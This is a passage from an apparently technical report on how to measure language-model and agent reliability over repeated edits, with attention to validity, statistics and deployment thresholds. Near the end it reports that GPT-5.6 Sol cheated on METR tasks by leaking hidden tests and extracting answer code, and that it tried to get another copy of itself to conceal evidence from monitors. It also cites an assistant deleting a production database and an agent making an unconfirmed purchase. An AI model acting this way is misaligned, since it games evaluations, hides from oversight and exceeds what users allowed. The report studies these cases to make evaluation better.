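For pass/fail results, McNemar's test is even simpler. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it to compare which tasks an agent solves on every attempt under two settings. The test counts only the tasks whose result changed. If b tasks got worse and c got better, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A net loss of 12 tasks gives 5.1 if 20 got worse and 8 got better, but only 1.3 if 60 got worse and 48 got better. Readers can't distinguish these cases if an evaluator publishes only the drop.

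### Does accuracy already predict robustness?

If accurate models were always robust, nobody would need a separate robustness score. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, arguing that robustness emerges once a model has mastered a task and that researchers may not need to measure it so much.

The study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with topics ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question came in 24 versions, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions, whether or not that answer was correct.

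Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across the combinations of model and dataset. In ToRR, a separate benchmark of questions about tables, the correlation between performance and robustness was 0.91. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on a task is a reliable sign that a model will be consistent on it.

This is good evidence that models are more consistent on easy tasks. It is less useful for choosing a model, because average accuracy ranged from 45% on the hardest dataset to 97% on the easiest, and differences that large can produce a high correlation by themselves. Within one dataset, models with almost the same accuracy can differ a lot in robustness. On film reviews, all nine models were 95% to 97% accurate, but their robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. On yes/no reading questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss were one point apart in accuracy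 but 22 points apart in robustness (78% and 56%).

The ToRR results also vary by dataset. Calculated from the paper's scores for 14 models, the correlation between performance and robustness is about 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions but −0.1 on FinQA, a set of financial questions. The weakest model on FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B, had a performance score of 0.04 and the highest robustness score. ToRR measures robustness by how little the score for each question changes, and a model that almost always fails has scores with little room to change.

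Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compare their models with a random baseline, which assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every question and in every version. The models were much more consistent than the baseline, but almost any model would be, because questions differ in difficulty. Pass^k is usually higher than the simple formula predicts for the same reason.

The study's stated limitations are that it tested no closed models, strong attacks or tool use. For repeated transformation, the bigger limitation is that every version is a single light change to the original question, so the study can't show whether an accurate model stays accurate over ten rounds. Early accuracy may not predict this, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 began the document test with nearly equal scores and ended far apart.

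Accuracy seems a weaker guide to consistency in two other benchmarks. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models on three difficult datasets, varying the prompt, the order of the answer choices and the random seed. Its consistency rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree.

They found that accuracy and consistency were correlated, and that models were much more consistent on easy maths problems than on hard ones, which fits the view of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. But there were large exceptions. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had similar consistency across different prompts (72% and 70.8%), although the newer model was 6.6 points more accurate. Qwen2 7B, the smallest model, had low accuracy but the highest consistency across random seeds on two of the datasets (95.8% and 92.5%).

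Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change, and a simple accuracy drop won't show this. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied by only 2.3 points between seeds, but the model gave the same answer with all five seeds on just 37.9% of questions.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (2026), Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow tested 11 models on four business tasks, such as summarising support cases. They changed the wording, the order of the instructions, the output format or the language. Their score is 1 minus the share of answers that changed in both content and quality, so both improvements and losses lower it.

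Ministral 3 8B scored 89.4 overall, ahead of the far larger gpt-oss-120b at 87.3. The paper presents this as evidence that training can matter more than size. It doesn't report ordinary accuracy, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether accuracy predicts robustness. The overall score also hides a serious weakness, since Ministral scored only 58 when it had to write its answers in YAML, a common file format.

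The study gave each model the identical prompt twice, a control that most studies lack. Ministral scored 98.3 on this control and gpt-oss-120b scored 93.5. Across the five kinds of prompt change, they averaged 87.5 and 84.9. Ministral therefore dropped 10.8 points from its own baseline, and gpt-oss-120b dropped 8.6. Ministral's answers are more consistent overall, but changing the prompt affects them more.

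Accuracy is a reasonable first guide to which tasks are safe, but a poor way to choose between models that are about equally accurate. Similarly, pass rate is easier to measure than ASL and ranks most pairs of models in the same order, but ranking by ASL reverses nearly one pair in ten.

### When the drop is enough

A simple accuracy drop is enough if the model will transform each piece of work only once. For example, a company that uses a model to translate help pages, always from the human-written originals, needs to know how many pages are wrong after one translation. It doesn't need a survival curve over ten translations.

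A simple accuracy drop can also be enough if the depth is fixed and known. If a pipeline always rewrites a program three times before anyone uses it, the evaluator can measure the drop at depth 3 and ignore other depths. This doesn't work if the pipeline might later grow to six steps, or if people read a document between edits, since an error at the second edit matters even if the fifth removes it.

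If two models' accuracy curves don't cross, testing at a single depth is enough to rank them. To check this, the evaluator first has to measure the full curves on a pilot set large enough to reveal a crossing. The depth still matters, because curves can meet without crossing. Model C is never ahead of model A, for example, but A leads by 25 points at round 5 and the two are tied at round 10.

The pass rate at that depth is then the right number for ranking models, because ranking by the drop can still put the worse model first. If one model falls steadily from 95% to 80% and another from 70% to 65%, the first has the higher pass rate at every depth, but its drop is three times as large.

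## How would one check that a score tracks real reliability?

A pass rate at the depth people use needs little justification, because it counts the failures they would see. An area, a survival time or an ASL measures those failures less directly, so it needs evidence that models with better scores also fail less in real work. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality, which nobody can measure directly, and they call it a question of *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for language models as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

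### Four checks

The most basic check is to rerun the test with new tasks and a reworded prompt, then compare the change in each model's score with the gaps between models. ASL's rankings passed a check like this, but individual scores can change a lot. OpenCoder 8B fell from 6.490 to 2.913 when Fang and colleagues reworded the request for a summary, which would take it from 35th place to 84th. Repeatability alone is also weak evidence that a score tracks reliability, because a measure unrelated to reliability can be perfectly repeatable.

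A score should also correlate more strongly with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) than with measures of different properties (discriminant validity). To test this, an evaluator could give the same models two robustness tests and two accuracy tests. The robustness scores should correlate more with each other than with either accuracy score. GPT-4o and o3 have scores on both the code loop and Laban and colleagues' document test. o3 scores higher on both, by 0.34 on ASL's ten-point scale and by about 33 points out of 100 on the documents, but two models can't establish a correlation.

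Even a high correlation between two scores may mean little if the models differ in size, because bigger models can do better on both. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applied a standard method for finding a few hidden abilities behind many scores to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The method produced one dominant factor, which appeared to be a proxy for model size.

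A third kind of evidence comes from changing the output deliberately. The score should fall if the change damages the output and stay the same if the change is harmless. Laban and colleagues did part of this by deleting pieces of documents and checking that the score fell far enough. For ASL, one could give GPT-4 Turbo two versions of the consecutive-integers description, one that drops the ban on duplicates and one that only changes the wording. Its similarity rating should fall for the first and stay near 1 for the second.

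Finally, the score should predict something outside the test, such as how often people have to repair the model's work (predictive validity). Pass@1 may predict that too and takes less testing to measure, so the decisive check is whether the score predicts repairs better than pass@1 alone.

### What a score has to add to pass@1

Nearly 10% of model pairs change order between the pass@1 and ASL rankings (section 7). If both scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95.

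Suppose that each also has a correlation of 0.70 with the share of a model's work that needs no repair. A paper could truthfully report that ASL predicts real reliability, but nearly all of that prediction would come from what ASL shares with pass@1. The partial correlation measures what remains once pass@1 is taken into account:

(0.70 − 0.95 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.95²) × (1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.16

Pass@1 alone would explain 49% of the variation between models, and both scores together would explain 50.3%. A gain that small would hardly justify the extra testing, and an evaluator would need more than 300 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it.

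Choosing models with almost the same pass@1 but very different robustness scores makes any effect of the robustness score much easier to see. A random selection will contain few such models when the two scores are so closely related.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) proposes ranking agent configurations by predictive validity, the correlation between their ranks inside and outside the original sample. The paper draws on fourteen parallel studies of one industrial benchmark and argues that rankings from aggregate scores do not carry over to unfamiliar settings. Its direct evidence for unstable ranks comes from competitions in which entrants moved from public to hidden tests. Predictive validity is a better standard than the average score on familiar tasks, but doing well on a hidden test does not establish reliability in real use. A robustness score could also have high predictive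 validity only because it reflects accuracy, which carries over from one set of tasks to the next, so the predictive validity of pass@1 should be measured too.

### A study, step by step

Suppose a software company wants to know whether a ten-round code loop helps it choose a model to maintain its programs. It can try 30 models from ten developers.

1. Fix the score and the depth. If the company's code usually goes through six rewrites, the score could be the share of initially solved tasks that are still correct after six. The researchers publish this choice before they see any outcomes, together with the rules for crashes and missing runs. Otherwise they could try several depths and report the one that worked. (Patel's paper also ends with a pre-registered design for a pilot study.)
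2. Choose the outcome. Here it is the share of jobs in which an engineer repairs or reverts the model's change within 60 days. Companies also revert good code when their plans change, so two engineers who don't know which model wrote it record the reason. Repairs made during review count too, or careful reviewers would make a bad model look reliable.
3. Assign jobs to models at random. If managers gave the hardest jobs to the strongest models, those models might need the most repairs.
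4. Give pass@1 an equal budget. The code loop makes about 13 calls per task, so pass@1 should get about 13 attempts at each task, or 13 times as many tasks. Otherwise the loop might predict better only because it measures the same ability with less noise.
5. Hold out models and tasks. The researchers leave out all the models from one developer, fit the prediction on the rest, and predict repairs for the models they left out. They repeat this for every developer, then do the same with kinds of job, such as database changes.
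6. Compare the errors of three predictions. One uses pass@1, model size and release date. Another adds the pass rate at depth six, and the last adds the robustness score instead. If the plain pass rate at depth six does as well, the company doesn't need the more complicated score.
7. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling developers, keeping each developer's models together.

A customer-service company could run the same study and count workflows that end with a person taking over.

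The fifth step is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues held out 20% of their conversations, but they split them so that each model made up the same share of both parts. All nine models therefore appear in both the training and the test data. The researchers also asked every model the same questions, so a question can appear in both parts. Their results show how well the forecaster works on new conversations with models it was trained on, but a buyer may need to know how well it works on a newly released model.

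### Why 30 models may count as ten

If each of the 30 models handles 400 jobs, the company has 12,000 outcomes, which is plenty for estimating each model's repair rate. But it has at most 30 observations for testing whether models with higher scores need fewer repairs, because each model has only one score.

Suppose the partial correlation between the score and the outcome is 0.5, which would be a large and useful effect. With 30 independent models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73. With ten, it runs from about −0.25 to 0.87, so the data couldn't rule out a partial correlation that is zero, meaning the score adds nothing, or even negative.

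Thirty real models can be worth closer to ten because many share training data, methods or even an ancestor. The 96 models in the code loop include Llama 3.1 in three sizes and a version of each that other developers fine-tuned under the name Hermes 3. The two 70-billion-parameter versions have ASL scores of 6.023 and 5.983, which are hardly separate pieces of evidence. (The two smallest differ much more, at 2.640 and 4.446, so shared ancestry doesn't always produce the same score.)

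Model size can also make the score and the outcome correlate even if robustness has no effect on the outcome, because one developer's large models may do well on both and its small ones badly on both. Comparing models of similar size from different developers is more informative than adding another small model from a family already in the sample.

### Planting gradual and abrupt damage

A score that predicts repairs might still not distinguish gradual degradation from sudden collapse. Researchers can test this without waiting for field data by introducing the damage themselves.

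A test could use two sets of ten ledgers, with 100 entries in each ledger and a graded score equal to the percentage of entries that are still right. In the gradual set, a program corrupts one more entry in every ledger at each of ten steps. In the abrupt set, it corrupts ten entries in a ledger at once, at a different step for each ledger. Every ledger ends with ten wrong entries, and the two sets have the same average score at every step.

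| | Gradual set | Abrupt set |
|---|---|---|
| Average graded score at the end | 90 | 90 |
| Area under the average graded score | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Area under the survival curve, if any error is a failure (%) | 0 | 45 |
| Largest loss in one step, averaged over ledgers | 1 | 10 |

Nothing calculated from the average graded curve can tell these sets apart. Strict pass/fail scoring is worse because it makes each set look like the other. All the gradually damaged ledgers fail at step 1, which looks like a sudden collapse, while the abruptly damaged ones fail one at a time, which looks like a steady decline. The largest loss within each run correctly distinguishes the two sets.

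That test checks whether a score detects plunges. Testing for cliffs requires one set of runs that fail at about the same depth and another set that fail at scattered depths, as with models B and A respectively. The hazards and the largest one-round drop in the group's curve pass this test, but neither the area nor ASL reliably identifies a cliff.

To test unprovoked failure, the program can break the code in some runs and leave the description unchanged, and in other runs drop a requirement from the description first. The similarity ratings should differ between the two groups of runs.

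The same program can run between a strong model and the test and damage the model's output on a hidden schedule. This checks the whole procedure, including the software that reads the answers and any judge model. Some runs should get only harmless changes, such as renamed variables, to show how often the score falsely indicates a collapse. The person who calculates the scores shouldn't know which runs were damaged. Reducing the damage from one trial to the next shows how small a collapse the score can detect.

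### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Of these, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did, 35.2% compared it with similar benchmarks, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

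The 53.4% is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

In their review, Bean and colleagues recommend that when a property has several parts, each one be measured separately. ASL combines first-round accuracy, endurance and drift, so even if it made a good prediction, we couldn't tell which of the three was responsible.

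### Fifteen models with failing tools and reworded requests

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability in much more detail. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research and file-handling tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, and again with reworded requests, altered data formats and simulated tool failures.

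They used these runs to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. If p is a model's success rate on one task, outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. One that has a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04 in the long run, though with only five runs its expected score is about 0.23. The measure distinguishes these two models even though they have the same accuracy, but scores from different numbers of runs aren't comparable. Readers found a mistake in this calculation in an earlier version of the paper. Testing the calculation on invented models whose correct scores are known is a good way to catch such mistakes.

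Most models scored near the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, but their scores differed a lot when only the wording of the request changed. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures well but rewording badly.

The simulated failures may have been rare. The test software starts a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees an error. If the experiments worked that way, an error reached the agent in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and an agent that made ten calls would see no error in about 81% of runs.

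Some of the changes meant to be harmless may have altered the request. In one example, a customer has "3 checked bags", but the reworded version mentions three bags without saying that they are checked. An agent that got the baggage wrong would lose points because the request had changed. A person should check the planted changes before anyone treats the drop in score as a lack of robustness.

The study also included an accidental test of its scores. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy rose, and so did predictability, because models no longer lost points for being confident in right answers that the key had marked wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, which is reasonable because an agent can repeat the same answer whether or not the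 key is right. However, removing tasks also changed the mix of easy and hard ones, which may have affected the scores.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't automatically bring reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which supports this conclusion. But two of the three robustness measures had little room to rise, which may be part of the reason overall reliability improved so little.

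### The missing link to real failures

Little evidence connects any of these scores to failures in actual use. Rabanser and colleagues discuss three well-known incidents: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They match each incident to measures that could have given a warning and conclude that testing could have identified all three weaknesses beforehand.

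That is plausible, but it isn't a prediction. They didn't calculate scores for those three systems or compare them with similar systems that caused no trouble. With twelve measures to choose from, at least one will fit almost any failure after it has happened.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering. It reports that systems with strong benchmark results often were not reliably useful, and that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent. Documented cases can show that such failures happen, but not how often, because disappointing deployments may attract more attention than uneventful ones. They also don't show that a robustness score would have done better than the benchmarks.

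Fang and colleagues go further in their conclusion and say that ASL "correlates meaningfully with software system performance". The paper doesn't test this. It doesn't measure any software system's performance outside the loop, and its stability checks compare ASL only with ASL under other settings. The advice to put ASL ahead of pass@1 when choosing a model for agents therefore rests on the argument that the loop resembles an agent's work. The argument is reasonable, but the study above could show that it's wrong.

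In the table, a dash marks a check with no result in the work described so far.

| Score | Repeats | Agrees with similar measures | Responds correctly to known changes | Separates gradual from sudden | Predicts real outcomes beyond pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | Ranks can change with depth | — | — | No | — |
| ASL | Ranks mostly do | — | — | Not reliably | — |
| Document reconstruction score | — | Partly | Yes, for deletions | Yes, if taken after every round trip | — |
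| Meltdown detector | — | — | No, it misses loops | No | — |
| Conversation risk forecast | — | — | — | — | Tested only inside the benchmark |
| Rabanser and colleagues' reliability measures | — | — | Partly | They don't track depth | Matched to three failures afterwards |

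## When can a good score mislead about fitness for deployment?

Whether a model is good enough for a job depends on how many steps the job has, how often it has to succeed, and what a failure costs. Suppose a company wants a model to make 20 successive edits to each of its ledgers. A clerk who never makes mistakes would cost $42 per ledger, the model costs $2, and repairing a ruined ledger costs $800. The model saves $40 per ledger before repairs, so it is cheaper overall only if it ruins fewer than 5% of them, which means a success rate above 95% over 20 edits. If a repair cost $8,000, the success rate would have to be above 99.5%.

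### Twenty edits at 95% success

If the hazard h is the same at every edit, the company needs:

(1 − h)^20 ≥ 0.95, so h ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.26%

To complete 95% of 20-edit runs without a failure, a model can fail on only about one edit in 390. To support this success rate with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 59 full runs without a failure. If the true success rate were 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. With 58 runs it would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit.

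| Success rate needed over 20 edits | Highest constant hazard per edit | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 0.26% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 299 | 473 |

The evaluator has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow, because someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 59 successes in a row. Allowing no failures rejects many good models, since a model with a true success rate of 99% has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs.

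Testing single edits instead works only if the twentieth edit is as safe as the first. In that case, 1,169 single edits without a failure would support the same hazard. Model B never fails before round 5, so it would pass any number of one-edit tests.

An average over depths can't replace the full runs either. Over 20 edits, a model with a constant hazard of 0.26% per edit has an area under the survival curve of about 0.97. A model that never fails before the last edit and then ruins 53% of the ledgers has about the same area. Averaging over tasks causes a similar problem. A model that succeeds on 99% of recipes and 91% of ledgers averages 95% on an equal mix, but this company has only ledgers, so the relevant success rate is 91%.

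The document test also has 20 edits, so it shows roughly how demanding this standard is. Laban and colleagues found at least one critical failure, a loss of ten points or more in one round trip, in 38.1% of runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested. A constant hazard of about 2.4% per edit would produce that result, and this hazard is nine times what the company can accept. The 38.1% covers 52 kinds of document, so the rate for ledgers could be higher or lower, and newer models would need their own test.

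### When the test is shorter than the job

Qwen2.5-72B solved every chain task with two or four steps but only 13% of those with 16 steps (section 6). In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal points out that reviewers who looked only at the short tasks would have had every reason to approve the model.

A confidence interval would have shown that the perfect score at four steps was weak evidence about longer tasks, even without a sudden collapse. If there were 15 runs at each length, succeeding in all 15 at four steps rules out only success rates below 82%. A model that succeeds 82% of the time at four steps, with a constant hazard, would succeed only 45% of the time at 16.

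Short tests can also mislead because an early lead may not last. In the document test, Mistral Large 3 led Gemini 3 Flash by 82.4 to 76.0 after two edits, but after 20 they were nearly level, at 35.5 and 35.8. Even 20 edits are too few for some purposes. In a longer version of the test, GPT 4.1 fell from 49.3 after 20 edits to 33.3 after 100.

### Inputs that the test leaves out

In the code loop, a model works from descriptions it wrote itself, but users and other software may write very differently. The small DeepSeek model in section 1, for example, failed almost every task when the researchers rearranged the layout. The loop would reveal this weakness only if the model produced a similar layout on its own.

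Real work also comes with irrelevant material. Laban and colleagues tested models with related files that the edits didn't require, then without them. Removing the files raised GPT 5.4's score after 20 edits from 71.5 to 77.8, and GPT 5.2's from 66.1 to 74.5. After two edits, removing them had changed each model's score by less than one point, so a short test would have made the files look almost harmless.

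The software around the model can also differ between testing and deployment. Companies often cut old parts of a conversation to save time and money. Mittal found that each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 0.64 with the full history and 0.50 with a shortened one. From 2 to 32 steps, the odds therefore fell by a factor of about 6 with the full history and 16 with the shortened one. A company that tests with the full history and later shortens it could get much worse results than its test suggested.

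Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and actual work is large even at the leading AI companies. He compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI, and concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice. He thinks one reason is that benchmarks need tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems.

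That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. Staff may give a model different tasks from those in a benchmark, and may judge success by a different standard.

### A small group that fails at once

In the document test, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had lost ten points or more after the first round trip, although its mean score of 96.8 looked safe. If those runs were the company's ledgers, the model would have exceeded the 5% limit after two of the 20 edits.

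A random sample of jobs may not include any from a small group. If the model always ruins one unusual ledger format, and 1% of the company's ledgers use it, there is a 55% chance that 59 random runs won't include any of them. The overall success rate might still be acceptable, but a client whose ledgers all use that format would have every one ruined. Supporting a 95% success rate for that client would take 59 successful runs on that client's ledgers.

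Evaluators can use known weaknesses to decide which groups to test separately. Laban and colleagues labelled each edit with the operations it required. GPT 5.2 did worse on edits that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting and merging files or classifying entries, than on local changes to the text. Edits that combined several operations were also harder than those with only one. A company that mostly splits and merges ledgers should therefore expect more failures than the average across all edits.

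### Errors that a check would catch

A test may count an error as final even though people or software would have caught it in real work. In 21% of Mittal's runs, the model produced at least one reply that the software couldn't read as a valid action. Software can detect such a reply immediately and ask for another, but a wrong account balance in a valid reply is much harder to notice.

A score that counts obvious and hidden errors equally can favour the wrong model. Suppose one model ruins 10% of ledgers, always by producing a file that won't open, and another ruins 6% by changing some of the amounts. The second model scores better. But if the company's software rejects unreadable files, a clerk can redo all the first model's failures before they cause harm, while the software accepts the second model's altered ledgers.

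A check that works for one model may also miss most of another's errors. Counting the entries in a ledger detects deletions, which caused most of the losses for the weakest models in the document test. The same count would miss most of the damage done by Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, which mainly corrupted content rather than deleting it (section 5).

Some evidence of detection comes from actual use. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol found misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and shared these incidents, but warns that future models might learn to evade the monitoring. The incidents don't show what share of the misbehaviour OpenAI caught, so a company couldn't use them to estimate how many failures its own checks would prevent.

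### Scores that go out of date

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools, and changing any of them can change the result a lot. OpenCoder 8B's ASL fell by more than half when Fang and colleagues reworded the request for a summary (section 8). In the document test, GPT 4.1's final score fell from 49.5 to 40.4 when it worked with file and code tools.

A newer model's advantage after a few edits can disappear after many. GPT 5 scored higher than GPT 4.1 after two edits (91.5 against 88.9) but slightly lower after 20 (48.3 against 49.5). The difference after 20 edits is too small to show that GPT 5 was worse, but a company that switched because of the two-edit score might have gained nothing on its 20-edit jobs.

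Published scores can also lag behind the models on sale. METR's page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that some models may not be measured until some time after release, or at all. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and in August OpenAI issued a document on updates to GPT-5.6. Anyone relying on the June result after that would have needed to check whether it still applied to their version.

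It may become harder to tell when a good score is misleading. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track were also getting harder to measure.

A score can change even if the model doesn't. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimates for the same models shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. New testing software accounted for a smaller part of the change.

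After an update, a company should ideally repeat all 59 runs, but a smaller test can still catch a serious problem. If the update raised the failure rate to 20%, ten runs would have an 89% chance of including at least one failure.

### Three readings for one model

The definition of failure can matter more than the choice of score. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

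METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks it solves half the time, in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

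The three readings come from the same attempts by the same model, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend led it to believe that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art.

Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a company that can't use work obtained that way. But the resulting score may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The score may also be too high, because any cheating that METR didn't detect counts as success.

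Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. Counting them as successes measures how often the model passes the test by any means, which is of little use to someone who needs the work done properly.

The rate of cheating may also differ in the company's own system. METR believes it can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. All three readings are for a 50% success rate, so they don't measure how long a task the model could complete 95% of the time.

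The 38.1% failure rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the ledgers has the same problem, because it includes only losses of at least ten points in a round trip. A company that can't accept a single wrong amount would count more runs as failures, while one that uses the ledgers only for rough totals might count fewer.

### Is a gradual decline safer than a cliff?

Gradual decline gives people more chances to intervene, provided they keep checking. Each ledger in section 8 ends up with ten of its 100 entries wrong, but the errors appear one at a time in one set of ledgers and all at once in the other. Suppose a reviewer checks ten randomly chosen entries after every step. With gradual damage, the reviewer has a 10% chance of finding an error after the first step and a 66% chance of having found one by the fourth, when four entries are wrong. With abrupt damage, the reviewer has a 67% chance of finding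 an error at the step where the damage happens, but ten entries are already wrong by then.

A reviewer who checks only the first step and then trusts the model will usually miss gradual damage. The damage is also easy to miss when people compare each version only with the previous one, since just one entry in 100 has gone wrong between them. Comparing the latest version with the original would show the accumulated damage, though the reviewer would have to allow for any intended changes.

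If a model always collapses suddenly at edit 12, a limit of 11 edits prevents every collapse. But suppose the collapse is equally likely at any edit from 3 to 21. The average is still 12, yet 47% of runs would collapse within the 11-edit limit. The company should therefore base the limit on the earliest collapses, not the average.

Mittal's results suggest that a step limit set for one model may not suit another. On the chain task, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 100% at four steps to 20% at eight, while Qwen2.5-72B still solved 87% at eight. A company that replaced Qwen2.5-72B with GPT-4o-mini and kept an eight-step limit would see most of its longest tasks fail. The decline also depended on the kind of task. Among tasks without tool calls, success fell fastest on string editing, because an early wrong edit spoiled everything after it.

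A depth limit also leaves the rest of the job unfinished. Starting a new conversation to finish it won't help if the document is already damaged. Models in the document test started a fresh session for every edit, but the documents still deteriorated. A restart helps only if it goes back to a checkpoint, a version that someone has checked.

Checking the work partway through and retrying failures can greatly improve the success rate. With a hazard of 2.4% per edit, a 20-edit job succeeds about 62% of the time. Suppose a perfect check follows every fifth edit, and the model gets one more try at any group of five that fails. If the second try is independent of the first, the success rate rises to 95%, with about 11% more edits. If the check catches only 80% of failures, the success rate rises to about 87.5%.

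Retries will probably help less than this, because the same tasks tend to fail again, as they did in METR's repeated runs (section 6). If a model fails the same edit every time, the company needs a person or a different model to do it.

There is little direct evidence on how well checkpoints and restarts work for long tasks. Mittal recommends checking individual steps but didn't test this, and Khanal and colleagues didn't test the restarts they proposed. Li and colleagues' conversation monitor raised alarms, but no one acted on them (section 3). A company that plans to use checkpoints should therefore include them in its own test by running the 59 jobs with all the checks and retries in place and counting how many ledgers are still wrong at the end.
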